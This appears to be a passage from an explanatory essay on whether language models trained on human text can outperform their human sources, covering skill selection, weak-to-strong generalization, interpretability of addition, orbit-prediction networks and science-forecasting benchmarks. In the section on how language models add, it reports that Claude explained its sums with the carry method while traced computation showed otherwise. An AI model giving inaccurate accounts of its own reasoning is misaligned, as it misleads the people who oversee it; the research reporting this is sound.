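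Voting can't help when most people share a misconception, but a model may still do well if the people who know a subject write most of what there is to read about it. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. They prove a condition for two experts, a and b:

average of (rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b) > 0

Here rₐ is how well expert a answers a question, and gₐ is the probability that expert a is the one who wrote about it. The average is over all the test questions. This means the better expert on a question must tend to be the one who writes about it.

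Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 20% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On an even mix of the two kinds of question, both score 55%. If both write equally often about each subject, a model that imitates their writing and is sampled at a temperature of 1 also scores 55%. If each instead writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the model scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%. It copies every error as often as the error appears in the text, but it outperforms both people because they write less about what they don't understand. A model at the minimum of its loss can therefore beat all its contributors without a change in temperature. The proof in *Transcendence* ruled this out only by assuming that all contributors write equally often about any given subject.

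To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and varied how closely experts kept to the areas they knew. In the strictest version, an expert who was right about 90% of one area and 5% of another would write down 90% of their beliefs about the first and 5% of those about the second. In the loosest version, the same expert would still write down 90% of their beliefs about the first area, but 24% of those about the second. The model did better the more closely experts kept to what they knew. With enough experts, its accuracy was nearly perfect even when each knew only 1% of the facts.

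Real writers may not keep to subjects they know well. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, described the same mechanism earlier and noted that it would make a model answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about astrology like an astrologer. He expects imitation to do worse than the average person on topics where the most talkative people are the least accurate.

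Cunningham also separates two benchmarks that are often both called "superhuman". A model can have a lower average error than the best single person, or it can do better than whichever person is best on each question. Selection achieves the first but can't achieve the second, because on any given question it needs somebody who already has the answer. In the example above, the imitator's 76% on legal questions is still well below the lawyer's 90%. Denoising can beat everyone on a single question, as the chess vote does, but only by choosing a move that many of the players already favour. Both routes outperform the contributors without any new method or result.

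### Students of weaker models

Another line of work appears to go further, because the student has only one teacher and the teacher is worse. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves. At OpenAI, they used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels are wrong.
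2. Fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct answers, as an estimate of the best it could do.

They measured how much of the gap between the teacher's score and this ceiling the student recovered. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a passage, a model of GPT-4's size typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2. With the smallest teachers, it recovered around 25%, but this rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, including those that contradicted the teacher. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of some small gaps, but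 almost nothing with the weakest teachers. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, where they recovered about 10% of the gap.

A student that learned to predict its teacher perfectly would make all the teacher's mistakes and do no better than the teacher. Burns and colleagues found that when the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student often improved at first and then got worse as training continued, because it began to learn the teacher's errors. But larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them.

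The most likely explanation is that the student already had most of the ability, and the teacher's labels mainly showed it which task to do. Burns and colleagues give this explanation themselves, and warn that the pretraining text contained plenty of human-level work on similar tasks, so the student had learned from much more than the teacher. The student's win over the teacher is good evidence that a network can have more ability than its latest training requires, but it doesn't show that the network outperformed the people who wrote its pretraining text.

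Later experiments support this explanation. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on hundreds of copies of two language models, saved at successive points in pretraining. The earliest copies did not beat their teachers, but later ones did, by a margin that grew and then levelled off. If the labels or the student's size explained its success, the early copies should have succeeded too.

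The teacher can also contribute knowledge of its own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) averaged results over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The students began at 75.1%, below their fine-tuned teachers at 79.2%, and reached 82.5% after training on the teachers' labels. They gained more on tasks where student and teacher had initially made different mistakes. On questions that the teacher got wrong but a student trained on correct answers got right, the students scored 71.9%, and this knowledge can't have come from the teacher. On questions where only the teacher was right, they scored 42.2%, so some of the teacher's knowledge seems to have carried over too, though luck probably accounts for part of that score because each question had only two possible answers.

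Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Voting works only when errors differ, so denoising may become less useful as models write more of the text their successors train on.

How much of the gap a student recovers also depends heavily on the training method. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent a week trying to improve existing methods on a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the gap. A team of Claude agents then worked for five more days and recovered 97%. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain vanished in production, so the 97% is not a safe general estimate of what students can recover.

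Chess gives clearer evidence that a network can contain information it doesn't use when choosing a move. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a transformer that predicts the move a human of a given rating would make. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which the network blundered when set to a beginner's rating but chose the best move when set to an expert's. Simple classifiers could identify 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity with about 96% accuracy, whatever the rating setting. Retraining only the final layer, which turns that activity into a choice of move, raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%.

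So the weak play did not come from missing knowledge. This supports the reply to the ceiling argument, which is that a predictor can contain knowledge its output doesn't show. But it does not show that a model can surpass the players it learned from, because Maia-2 had trained on the games of strong players as well as weak ones, and Jiao and colleagues chose positions in which it could already find the best move.

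### Facts that no contributor knew

The third route in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, skill generalization, is the only one in which no contributor knows the answer. Suppose one expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. A model trained on text from both might be able to answer who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, even though neither expert could.

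Abreu and colleagues trained a language model with a billion weights on single facts from experts who each knew one area. They added 80,000 examples that each combined two facts from the same expert's area, to teach the model what questions that combine facts look like. They then tested it on questions that needed facts from two different experts. The model knew nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly. Guessing the most common answer of the right type would have scored 20%.

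Accuracy rose steadily with more examples of combined facts, up to the 80,000 available. Rephrasing the single facts in several ways had a smaller effect, raising accuracy to 37%, and rephrasing the combined facts made no difference. Letting the model name the intermediate step, Galadron Abyss, before its final answer helped far more, and the model then got more than 60% right. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into skill selection, because each step is known to some expert.

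They also offer a reason why a network might learn to combine facts. Memorising every combined example would take 80,000 entries, whereas storing the single facts and looking up two in a row would take about 54,500, plus some fixed overhead for the extra step. If training favours the simpler solution, it should favour the second. By that count the experiment had enough examples, unless the fixed overhead is large, but the model still failed on two-thirds of the questions. The small transformers that could not learn multiplication from answers alone had a similar problem, and written working overcame it there too.

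A correct answer to one of these questions is a new result in the same modest sense as the timetable reader's route. Both facts were in the training text, but nobody had combined them. The method isn't new, because the text contained many examples of experts combining two facts they knew. Longer chains might lead to findings that people would value, but a model that gets each step right 60% of the time, independently of the others, will complete a five-step chain only about 8% of the time.

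None of the three routes covers a model that works out a skill or regularity absent from its contributors' thinking. Abreu and colleagues call this skill discovery and leave it to future work. Cunningham imagines a case much like Brahe's journal, in which the wording of the prompt would matter. A model asked where Venus will be on June 16 should answer with the astronomers' own theory, but it might use a better theory if it were given the opening words of an observation, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". He knew of no clear case of a language model doing this.

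## What methods trained networks turn out to use

To learn how a network reaches its answers, researchers record its internal activity, a long list of numbers for each token, and search for patterns. A pattern can be present without being used in the calculation, so they then change some of the numbers and see what happens to the answer. Much of this work concerns addition. Most people know the method taught in schools, so a network that adds in some other way is easy to recognise.

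### Adding by turning around a circle

In modular addition, numbers go back to zero when they reach a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add with a limit of 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and was given the answer to each, but not the steps to reach it. It received the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols, with no indication that 5 comes after 4.

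The method it learned is easier to follow with a limit of 7, where 5 + 4 = 2:

1. Turn each number into an angle. Seven numbers share the circle, so each step is 51.4°, which puts 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle.
2. Add the angles with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and a similar one for the sine. Here the cosine comes to (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43) = −0.22. Together with the sine, this gives an angle of 102.9°, which is two steps around the circle.
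3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its angle and the combined angle. The score is 1 if the two coincide and lower otherwise.
4. Do the same at other speeds, for example with steps twice as long, and add up the scores.

| Possible answer | Score, single steps | Score, double steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
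| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Adding the second speed increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.6. With a limit of 113, the slowest speed alone would be almost useless, because the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network used five faster speeds, with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as long as the slowest speed's. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

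Nanda and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network. It did no better than chance when they removed the five speeds from its activity, but slightly better than it originally had when they removed all the others instead. Replacing the network's scores with the formula above also cut its loss on new sums to about a fifth of its original value.

The program that made the training data only added the numbers and took the remainder, and the data contained no angles. The network therefore meets the standard for a new method. However, the identities are centuries old, so the network discovered nothing that mathematicians didn't already know.

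The network first memorised its training sums, getting all of them right and most others wrong. It began to answer nearly all the new ones correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a late jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the circular method had been growing gradually alongside the memorised answers, and that the jump came as those answers faded. The jump never came when they left out weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. Once the network had memorised its sums, the prediction loss put little pressure on it to change, but the penalty favoured one compact method over thousands of stored answers. Most pretraining text appears only a few times, so memorising helps a language model less, and more of the pressure to find a general method can come from the prediction loss.

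Other networks have learned similar methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that received the numbers as pictures and learned to add them with the same identities. In the networks studied in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), five frequencies were again both necessary and sufficient to preserve the solution. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

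For ordinary addition, whether circles appear can depend on how the software splits numbers into tokens. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), if an answer spans several three-digit tokens, the network has to compute each token as a sum that returns to 0 when it reaches 1,000, and circles appear. If the whole answer is one token, several strategies work, and whether circles appear depends on which version of gradient descent the researchers use.

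### How language models add

A network trained only on addition might use different methods from one that learned arithmetic from text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three language models with 6 to 8 billion weights on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

All three represent a number partly as a position along a line and partly as positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by turning around these circles, as the small network did. For 36 + 59, the angles would be:

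| Circle repeats every | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the sum shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, or very close |

On the largest circle, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle that repeats every 10, they are 36° apart, so noise is much less likely to change the last digit. Every circle places 95 and 195 at the same angle, so only the line separates them.

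Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J used the helix by giving it a sum and replacing its internal state for the first number with its state for a different number. The model's preference shifted towards the answer to the altered sum. They then repeated the experiment using only the nearest point on their fitted helix, which takes nine numbers to describe, instead of the full state of 4,096 numbers. At the most effective layer, this produced 86% of the shift. A curve without circles produced 37%, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

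Some layers of GPT-J receive the helices for the two numbers and others contain the helix for the sum, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that turns the first two helices into the third. They suspect it uses trigonometric identities. On some other tasks, including division, the helix worked less well than a general-purpose summary of the model's activity, so these models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

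Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds 36 and 59, and found two calculations running in parallel. One makes a rough estimate, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get an answer near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and something like a memorised addition table to get an answer that ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. The rough estimate therefore only has to be within 5 of the correct answer, and a larger error would make the final answer wrong by ten.

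When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method: 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They found no sign of this in the calculation they traced. They think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to do sums because that improved its predictions. Someone who read only the model's explanation would have concluded that it adds as people do.

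The part of the model that adds numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in passages that do not look like arithmetic. One was a table of astronomical measurements, in which a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. Another was a reference to volume 36 of *Polymer*, a journal that numbers its volumes from 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced this part with the one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

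The year in the reference is a small example of text that takes more work to predict than to write. The person who wrote it probably copied it from the journal's cover, whereas the model predicted it by adding.

### How unfamiliar these methods are

Some researchers doubt that language models have a single method of addition. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) attributes their arithmetic to a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and together make the right answer most likely. This explanation partly overlaps with the helix. A neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 5 fits both, because it follows a simple rule and also responds at one point on the circle that repeats every 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found many neurons with repeating patterns like this, and they accept that turning around circles may be one of several methods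 that a model combines.

Language models also rely heavily on the way people write numbers. A circle that repeats every 10 is useful to a network that learned arithmetic from text, because people count in tens. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal notation works like a helix, with each digit repeating at its own rate. In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), which examines sums of several numbers, a model does something close to what a child does on paper. Its internal states cluster by the digit it is about to write, and within each cluster by the amount carried from the previous column.

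Models seem to handle the carry differently from children, though. *Close enough?* (2026) describes an explanation for why models that add ten-digit numbers often get a digit wrong by one. The model holds the carry as a quantity that can drift, and noise sometimes pushes it over the boundary between one digit and the next. A child who makes a mistake is more likely to forget the carry altogether.

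*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how a language model solves problems that suit a circular method, such as finding the month five months after October. A network could get the answer, March, by moving around a circle of twelve months. Llama-3.1-8B instead adds 10 and 5 to get 15, using the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, then converts 15 to the third month. It handles hours and days of the week the same way, and just 28 neurons do much of the computation. Unlike the small network trained only on modular sums, a language model has ordinary addition to reuse, which takes less capacity than learning separate circles for months, days and hours.

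At least some of this counts as a new method by the standard set out earlier, because people do not teach one another to add by rotating angles. But a new method is not necessarily a good one, and GPT-J and Pythia got about a fifth of their two-digit sums wrong, more than a careful ten-year-old would. They were no better at arithmetic than the people who wrote their training text, and nobody has suggested that they discovered anything about numbers.

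### Predicting orbits without gravity

Some methods of predicting planetary motion explain far more than others, whereas any method of addition that always gives the right answer is as good as any other. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law of gravity both predict where a planet will be, but Newton's law also applies to tides, cannonballs and moons. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined which kind of understanding a network would acquire from positions alone.

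Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which turned each position into a pair of tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position.

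To find out what the predictions were based on, they devised a test called an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is the kind of pattern a system tends to assume when it has too little data to be sure. Someone who knows Newton's laws and sees a few measurements of an unfamiliar quantity will look for a rule that involves masses, distances and speeds. If the network has learned the same laws, it should do the same.

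MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) illustrates the simplest version with a frog that jumps along a row of lily pads and calls out "left", "right" or "stay". A network hears only the calls and learns to predict the next one. If the frog starts on the first pad, then "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both leave it on the second. The probe works as follows:

1. Give each pad a label of 0 or 1 at random.
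2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 sequences of calls, each with the label of the pad where the frog ended up.
3. Ask this copy to label new sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 different sets of labels, starting from a fresh copy of the network each time.

If the network keeps track of the frog's position, its copies should give the same label to any two sequences that end on the same pad, and often different labels to sequences that end on different pads. Vafa and colleagues scored both tendencies from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). With five pads, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although the call it rated most likely had always been legal. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92, so the weakness lies partly in the transformer's design.

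The researchers ran the same test on networks trained on moves from the board game Othello. Those networks nearly always predicted legal moves, but they tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The network had kept the information its training task needed and represented the rest less reliably. Pretraining on the moves still raised a transformer's accuracy at judging which player had more pieces from 75% to 96%.

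For the orbits, the hidden state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The labels were simple functions of these quantities, and the researchers compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model given the true state. The network often made similar predictions for solar systems in very different states, and different predictions for systems in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity, in which force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. They fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, then used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include the distance.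 The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions all five times, so the search program did not cause the failure.

Vafa's team also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's positions at 450 times and ten values of the force, and asked for the missing values. The prompt did not say that the values were forces, so the models had to infer this. Most of the results were poor, although all three models' training data certainly included Newton's law. The test was small and the models are now well out of date. MIT quotes Vafa as saying that the team asked only whether AI had made the leap so far, not whether it could.

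Learning about forces would have done little to improve the network's predictions. Planets pull on one another only weakly, so Vafa and colleagues left those pulls out of the simulation, and each planet followed a perfect ellipse. A network that could continue an ellipse would predict every position in the training data, and modeling gravity as well would not have lowered its loss.

### From Kepler to Newton

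*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examines what had gone wrong and whether small changes could fix it. One basic problem was how the first network represented space. Each of its 7,000 bins per coordinate was a separate token, so at the start of training a bin was no more similar to its neighbour than to one on the far side of the solar system, and the network had to learn the order of the bins from data. After training, the best straight-line fit to its internal representations accounted for about 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clumps. With distances this inaccurate, the network was unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

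More data reduces the problem, but more bins make it worse. In experiments with points moving back and forth along a line, Liu and colleagues found that when they doubled the number of bins, the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally accurate. Their simplest fix was to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

That caused a different problem, because small errors built up when the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, until the planet fell into the sun or flew away, much as the imitator drifts out of its lane. Liu and colleagues therefore added random errors to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong positions. With the right amount of noise, networks that used plain coordinates predicted better than those that used bins, however much data they had.

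Even then, the networks did not calculate forces precisely. The last change was to limit how far back they could look. In Newton's mechanics, two recent positions are enough to find the next one, provided that the time step is short:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1, the sun's pull accelerates it at a rate of 1, and the time step is 0.2. Its last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). Without the sun, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull moves it 0.04 to the left, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network given only two positions cannot fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the orbit, so it needs something equivalent to the force.

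Liu and colleagues searched the networks for both kinds of quantity. The force quantities were the strength and direction of the sun's pull. The ellipse quantities were the lengths of the two axes and a vector that gives the orbit's orientation and shape. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity a simple linear formula could recover from a network's activity.

| Positions the network could see | Forces | Ellipses |
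|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

The network with the short context learned something like Newton's method, and the one with the long context learned something like Kepler's. The long-context network also made better predictions, because fitting a curve to 100 positions averages out their errors. So if gradient descent can use the whole record, reducing the loss favours Kepler's method. To get a network that computes forces, the researchers had to shorten its context, which made its predictions worse.

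Liu and colleagues restricted the network's view because they knew that Newton's laws depend only on the recent past, so the network did not discover the Newtonian approach unaided. Every orbit in this experiment also had the same sun, so the network could not learn how force depends on the sun's mass. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot write down a law either. They found the forces because they knew what to look for, which a physicist looking for an unknown law would not know.

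### Whether the test erased the physics

A second reply is that the problem lies in how Vafa and colleagues tested their network. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, and fitted a linear formula that estimated the force from the network's activity. On 50 sets of unfamiliar solar systems, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was only 0.05. A formula fitted to the raw positions reached 0.45, so the force was easier to estimate from the network's activity than from the original data.

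They also found signs of the damage in the neurons that fine-tuning had changed most. Speed and distance were harder to read from these neurons than before, while mass was as easy to read. They attributed this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass as the sun. The narrow data may explain why the network did badly on our solar system. It is a weaker explanation for the five nonsensical formulas, because for those Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on about 9,000 systems whose stars varied in mass.

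Being able to read the force from a network is also weaker evidence than it sounds. By the formula above, anything that predicts the next position accurately has in effect computed the planet's acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Internò and colleagues derive a similar result, that physical quantities should be easier to read from networks with lower prediction error. In their experiments with simulated gas, they could read off the internal energy where the networks predicted well, but not in a simulated supernova, where every network predicted badly. A network that continues ellipses should therefore contain approximate forces too, and Liu and colleagues found that theirs did.

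Internò and colleagues searched for a formula that matched their readout and got a 1/r² term, as Newton's law requires, plus an extra expression that is not part of the law. The average error was still about 25%. The unchanged network clearly contained more physics than the fine-tuned one revealed, but it had not learned the law. The disagreement is partly about what counts as knowing the law. Vafa and colleagues asked whether the network relies on Newton's law when it learns something new, and information that a researcher can extract but the network does not use would fail that test.

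### Why training settles for a shortcut

Gradient descent strengthened rotations in one network and ellipses in another because each lowered the loss. The third premise of Yudkowsky's argument is that gradient descent strengthens whatever method lowers the loss, regardless of where the method comes from. But this also means a network can keep a shortcut if it predicts the training data as well as a general law would.

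A network is most likely to learn a general method when shortcuts fail on some of the data, or when their drawbacks outweigh their benefits. The network that learned to add could have kept its memorised sums, but training penalised the large weights they required. Claude's training text involved addition in so many contexts that learning a separate trick for each would have been inefficient. The simulated planets never disturbed one another, so their orbits never departed from ellipses. A simulation with two heavy planets in neighbouring orbits would produce such departures, and would be a fairer test of whether prediction alone can lead a network to learn the law of gravity.

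The orbit experiments are more favourable to Yudkowsky and Soares than the usual summary of them suggests, because the thought experiment about Brahe's journal requires Kepler's discovery, not Newton's. Liu and colleagues trained a network only on positions, and it came to represent the shape of each ellipse almost perfectly. Its task was much easier than Kepler's, because he had to work with observations made from a moving Earth, while the network's data showed every orbit from above with the sun at the centre. But it did derive the geometry from a list of positions, without any text stating that planets move in ellipses.

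## Tests on facts the authors of the training text did not know

Yudkowsky's argument starts with text that records things its writers could not have predicted, such as experimental results. If learning to predict such text teaches a model about the world, and not only about writers, a good enough model should predict new results better than experts in the field. Researchers have tested this by comparing how well models and people predict the same things. Others have trained models only on old text, so that anything that happened later can be used to test them.

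### Guessing the next token

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, measured people's skill at predicting text directly and found that GPT-3 was better. In their game, the player saw part of a web page, guessed the next token, saw the right answer and went on to the one after it. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right on average, while GPT-3 got 56%. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many weights as GPT-3, also did better than every player. A commonly cited estimate from 2020 had put people well ahead of GPT-3, but it relied on a long extrapolation from people's ratings of sentences.

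Practice hardly helped. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. Tokens are an awkward unit for people, though, and the gap became much smaller when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words.

Pretraining rewards good probabilities, not just good first guesses, so Shlegeris and colleagues also estimated people's loss. Nobody can quickly give probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so in a second game the players judged two candidates at a time. The estimate relies on this identity:

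p(true token) = 1 / Σ r(x)

Here r(x) is how likely the player thinks token x is compared with the true token, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose the true token after "The soup was too" is "hot", and a player thinks "salty" is half as likely, "cold" a quarter as likely, and all other tokens together a quarter as likely. The ratios, including 1 for "hot" itself, add up to 2, so the player has in effect given "hot" a probability of 50%. To avoid asking about every token, the researchers sampled the alternatives from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, and weighted the answers to correct for that sampling.

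By this estimate, people had a higher loss than GPT-2 small. The estimate is rough because players could choose only among 11 probabilities between 1% and 99%, and people are often bad at judging how sure they are.

Language models passed people years ago at next-token prediction, the task they train on, so human level was not a barrier there. This is limited evidence about reasoning, because a model can be superhuman at prediction and still be worse than people at most of the things they use language for. GPT-2, for example, wrote less coherent text than people do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. They add that prediction sometimes takes very broad knowledge, perhaps including how often rare names occur.

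### Picking the real result of an experiment

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built BrainBench, a test of the ability to predict how an experiment will turn out. It uses abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of 200 abstracts, changing the result but not the background or methods, for example by turning "decreases" into "increases". The task is to pick the real version.

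The 171 human experts who passed screening got 63.4% right, where guessing would give 50%. Counting only answers from the top fifth by self-rated expertise on each question raised this to 66.2%. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4%, and each beat the experts' average. The researchers measured each model's loss on both versions and took the one with the lower loss as its choice. This relies on the same skill that pretraining develops, since the models didn't have to answer a question.

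The models might already have been trained on the papers, so Luo, Rechardt and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation. They compared each model's loss on a passage with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it, because a passage that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict has probably been memorised. They found such signs for the Gettysburg Address but not for the BrainBench abstracts. However, this check would probably miss an abstract that appeared only once in the training data. For some models the researchers knew which articles were in the training data, and the measure hardly distinguished those articles from ones that were not.

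Two other checks are more convincing. The models did no better on abstracts from January 2023 than on those from October, even though the January studies had more time to circulate as drafts. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on published neuroscience papers, leaving out drafts and the test abstracts, and it still beat the experts.

When the researchers showed the models only the sentences with the altered result, accuracy fell sharply, so the models must have used the background and methods as well. This doesn't quite prove that they predicted the result from the experiment's design, because scientists write an abstract after they know the result, and the way they introduce the subject may hint at it. The human experts had the same hints but may have been worse at using them.

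The models also found different questions difficult than the experts did. Across the 200 cases, the difficulty of a question for a model had a correlation of only 0.15 with its difficulty for the experts, but 0.75 with its difficulty for another model. If the models had merely reproduced what a typical neuroscientist expects, they should have found the same questions difficult as neuroscientists do. They seem to have learned something else from the literature, though it could be a mixture of scientific regularities and habits of wording. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did well on BrainBench, which suggests that what they learned does not depend on reading as people do.

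BrainBench bears on Sutton's claim that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. The small model, trained only on text with no goal and no chance to act, identified the actual results of new experiments more often than people in the field did. Models tuned for conversation did worse than their base versions, so the ability came from pretraining, and later training partly hid it.

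But the models did not propose a finding of their own, since somebody else had thought of the experiment and written out both possible results. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues attribute the models' success to combining many noisy findings from a literature too large for anyone to read. If they are right, the models outperformed the contributors to that literature.

### Predicting results without two options

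Stating a result is much harder than choosing between two. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) had experts write 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. All the studies came out after March 2025, later than the tested models' training data. Some questions were multiple choice, and others asked for an explanation or a number. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, while a separate group of human experts scored about 20%. The strongest models scored slightly higher than the experts but were still wrong about three-quarters of the time. They were from the generation of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and later models may do better.

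The experts were much better at judging when their predictions were likely to be right. They were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered impossible to predict without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of their stated confidence.

On BrainBench, by contrast, models were right more often when they were confident. But Luo, Rechardt and colleagues calculated confidence from the difference between a model's losses on the two abstracts, while Sehwag and colleagues asked their models to state it. Those models may have been better calibrated than their stated confidence suggests, since models can misreport their own calculations, as Claude did when it explained how it adds. Checking this for the commercial models would require access to their probabilities.

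Sehwag and colleagues also gave the models notes on relevant earlier findings. Notes written by experts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. When the models wrote their own notes, accuracy often fell, because the notes added misleading assumptions or irrelevant details. These results are some evidence against the idea that the models already had the necessary knowledge and only needed a prompt to use it.

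### Forecasting which research idea will work

A similar test in AI research has a clearer answer. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. The model reads a description of both methods and predicts which one did better on most of the benchmarks. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that searched for relevant papers from before June 2024. They tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method was newer than that.

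The fine-tuned system got 77% right. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning got about 52%, and the reasoning model o3 scored about the same. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as wrong if the model's choice changed with the order. A system that guessed at random each time would score 25%, while one that guessed once per pair and kept the same answer would score 50%. So the original GPT-4.1 may have had some skill, and part of the gain from fine-tuning may be greater consistency.

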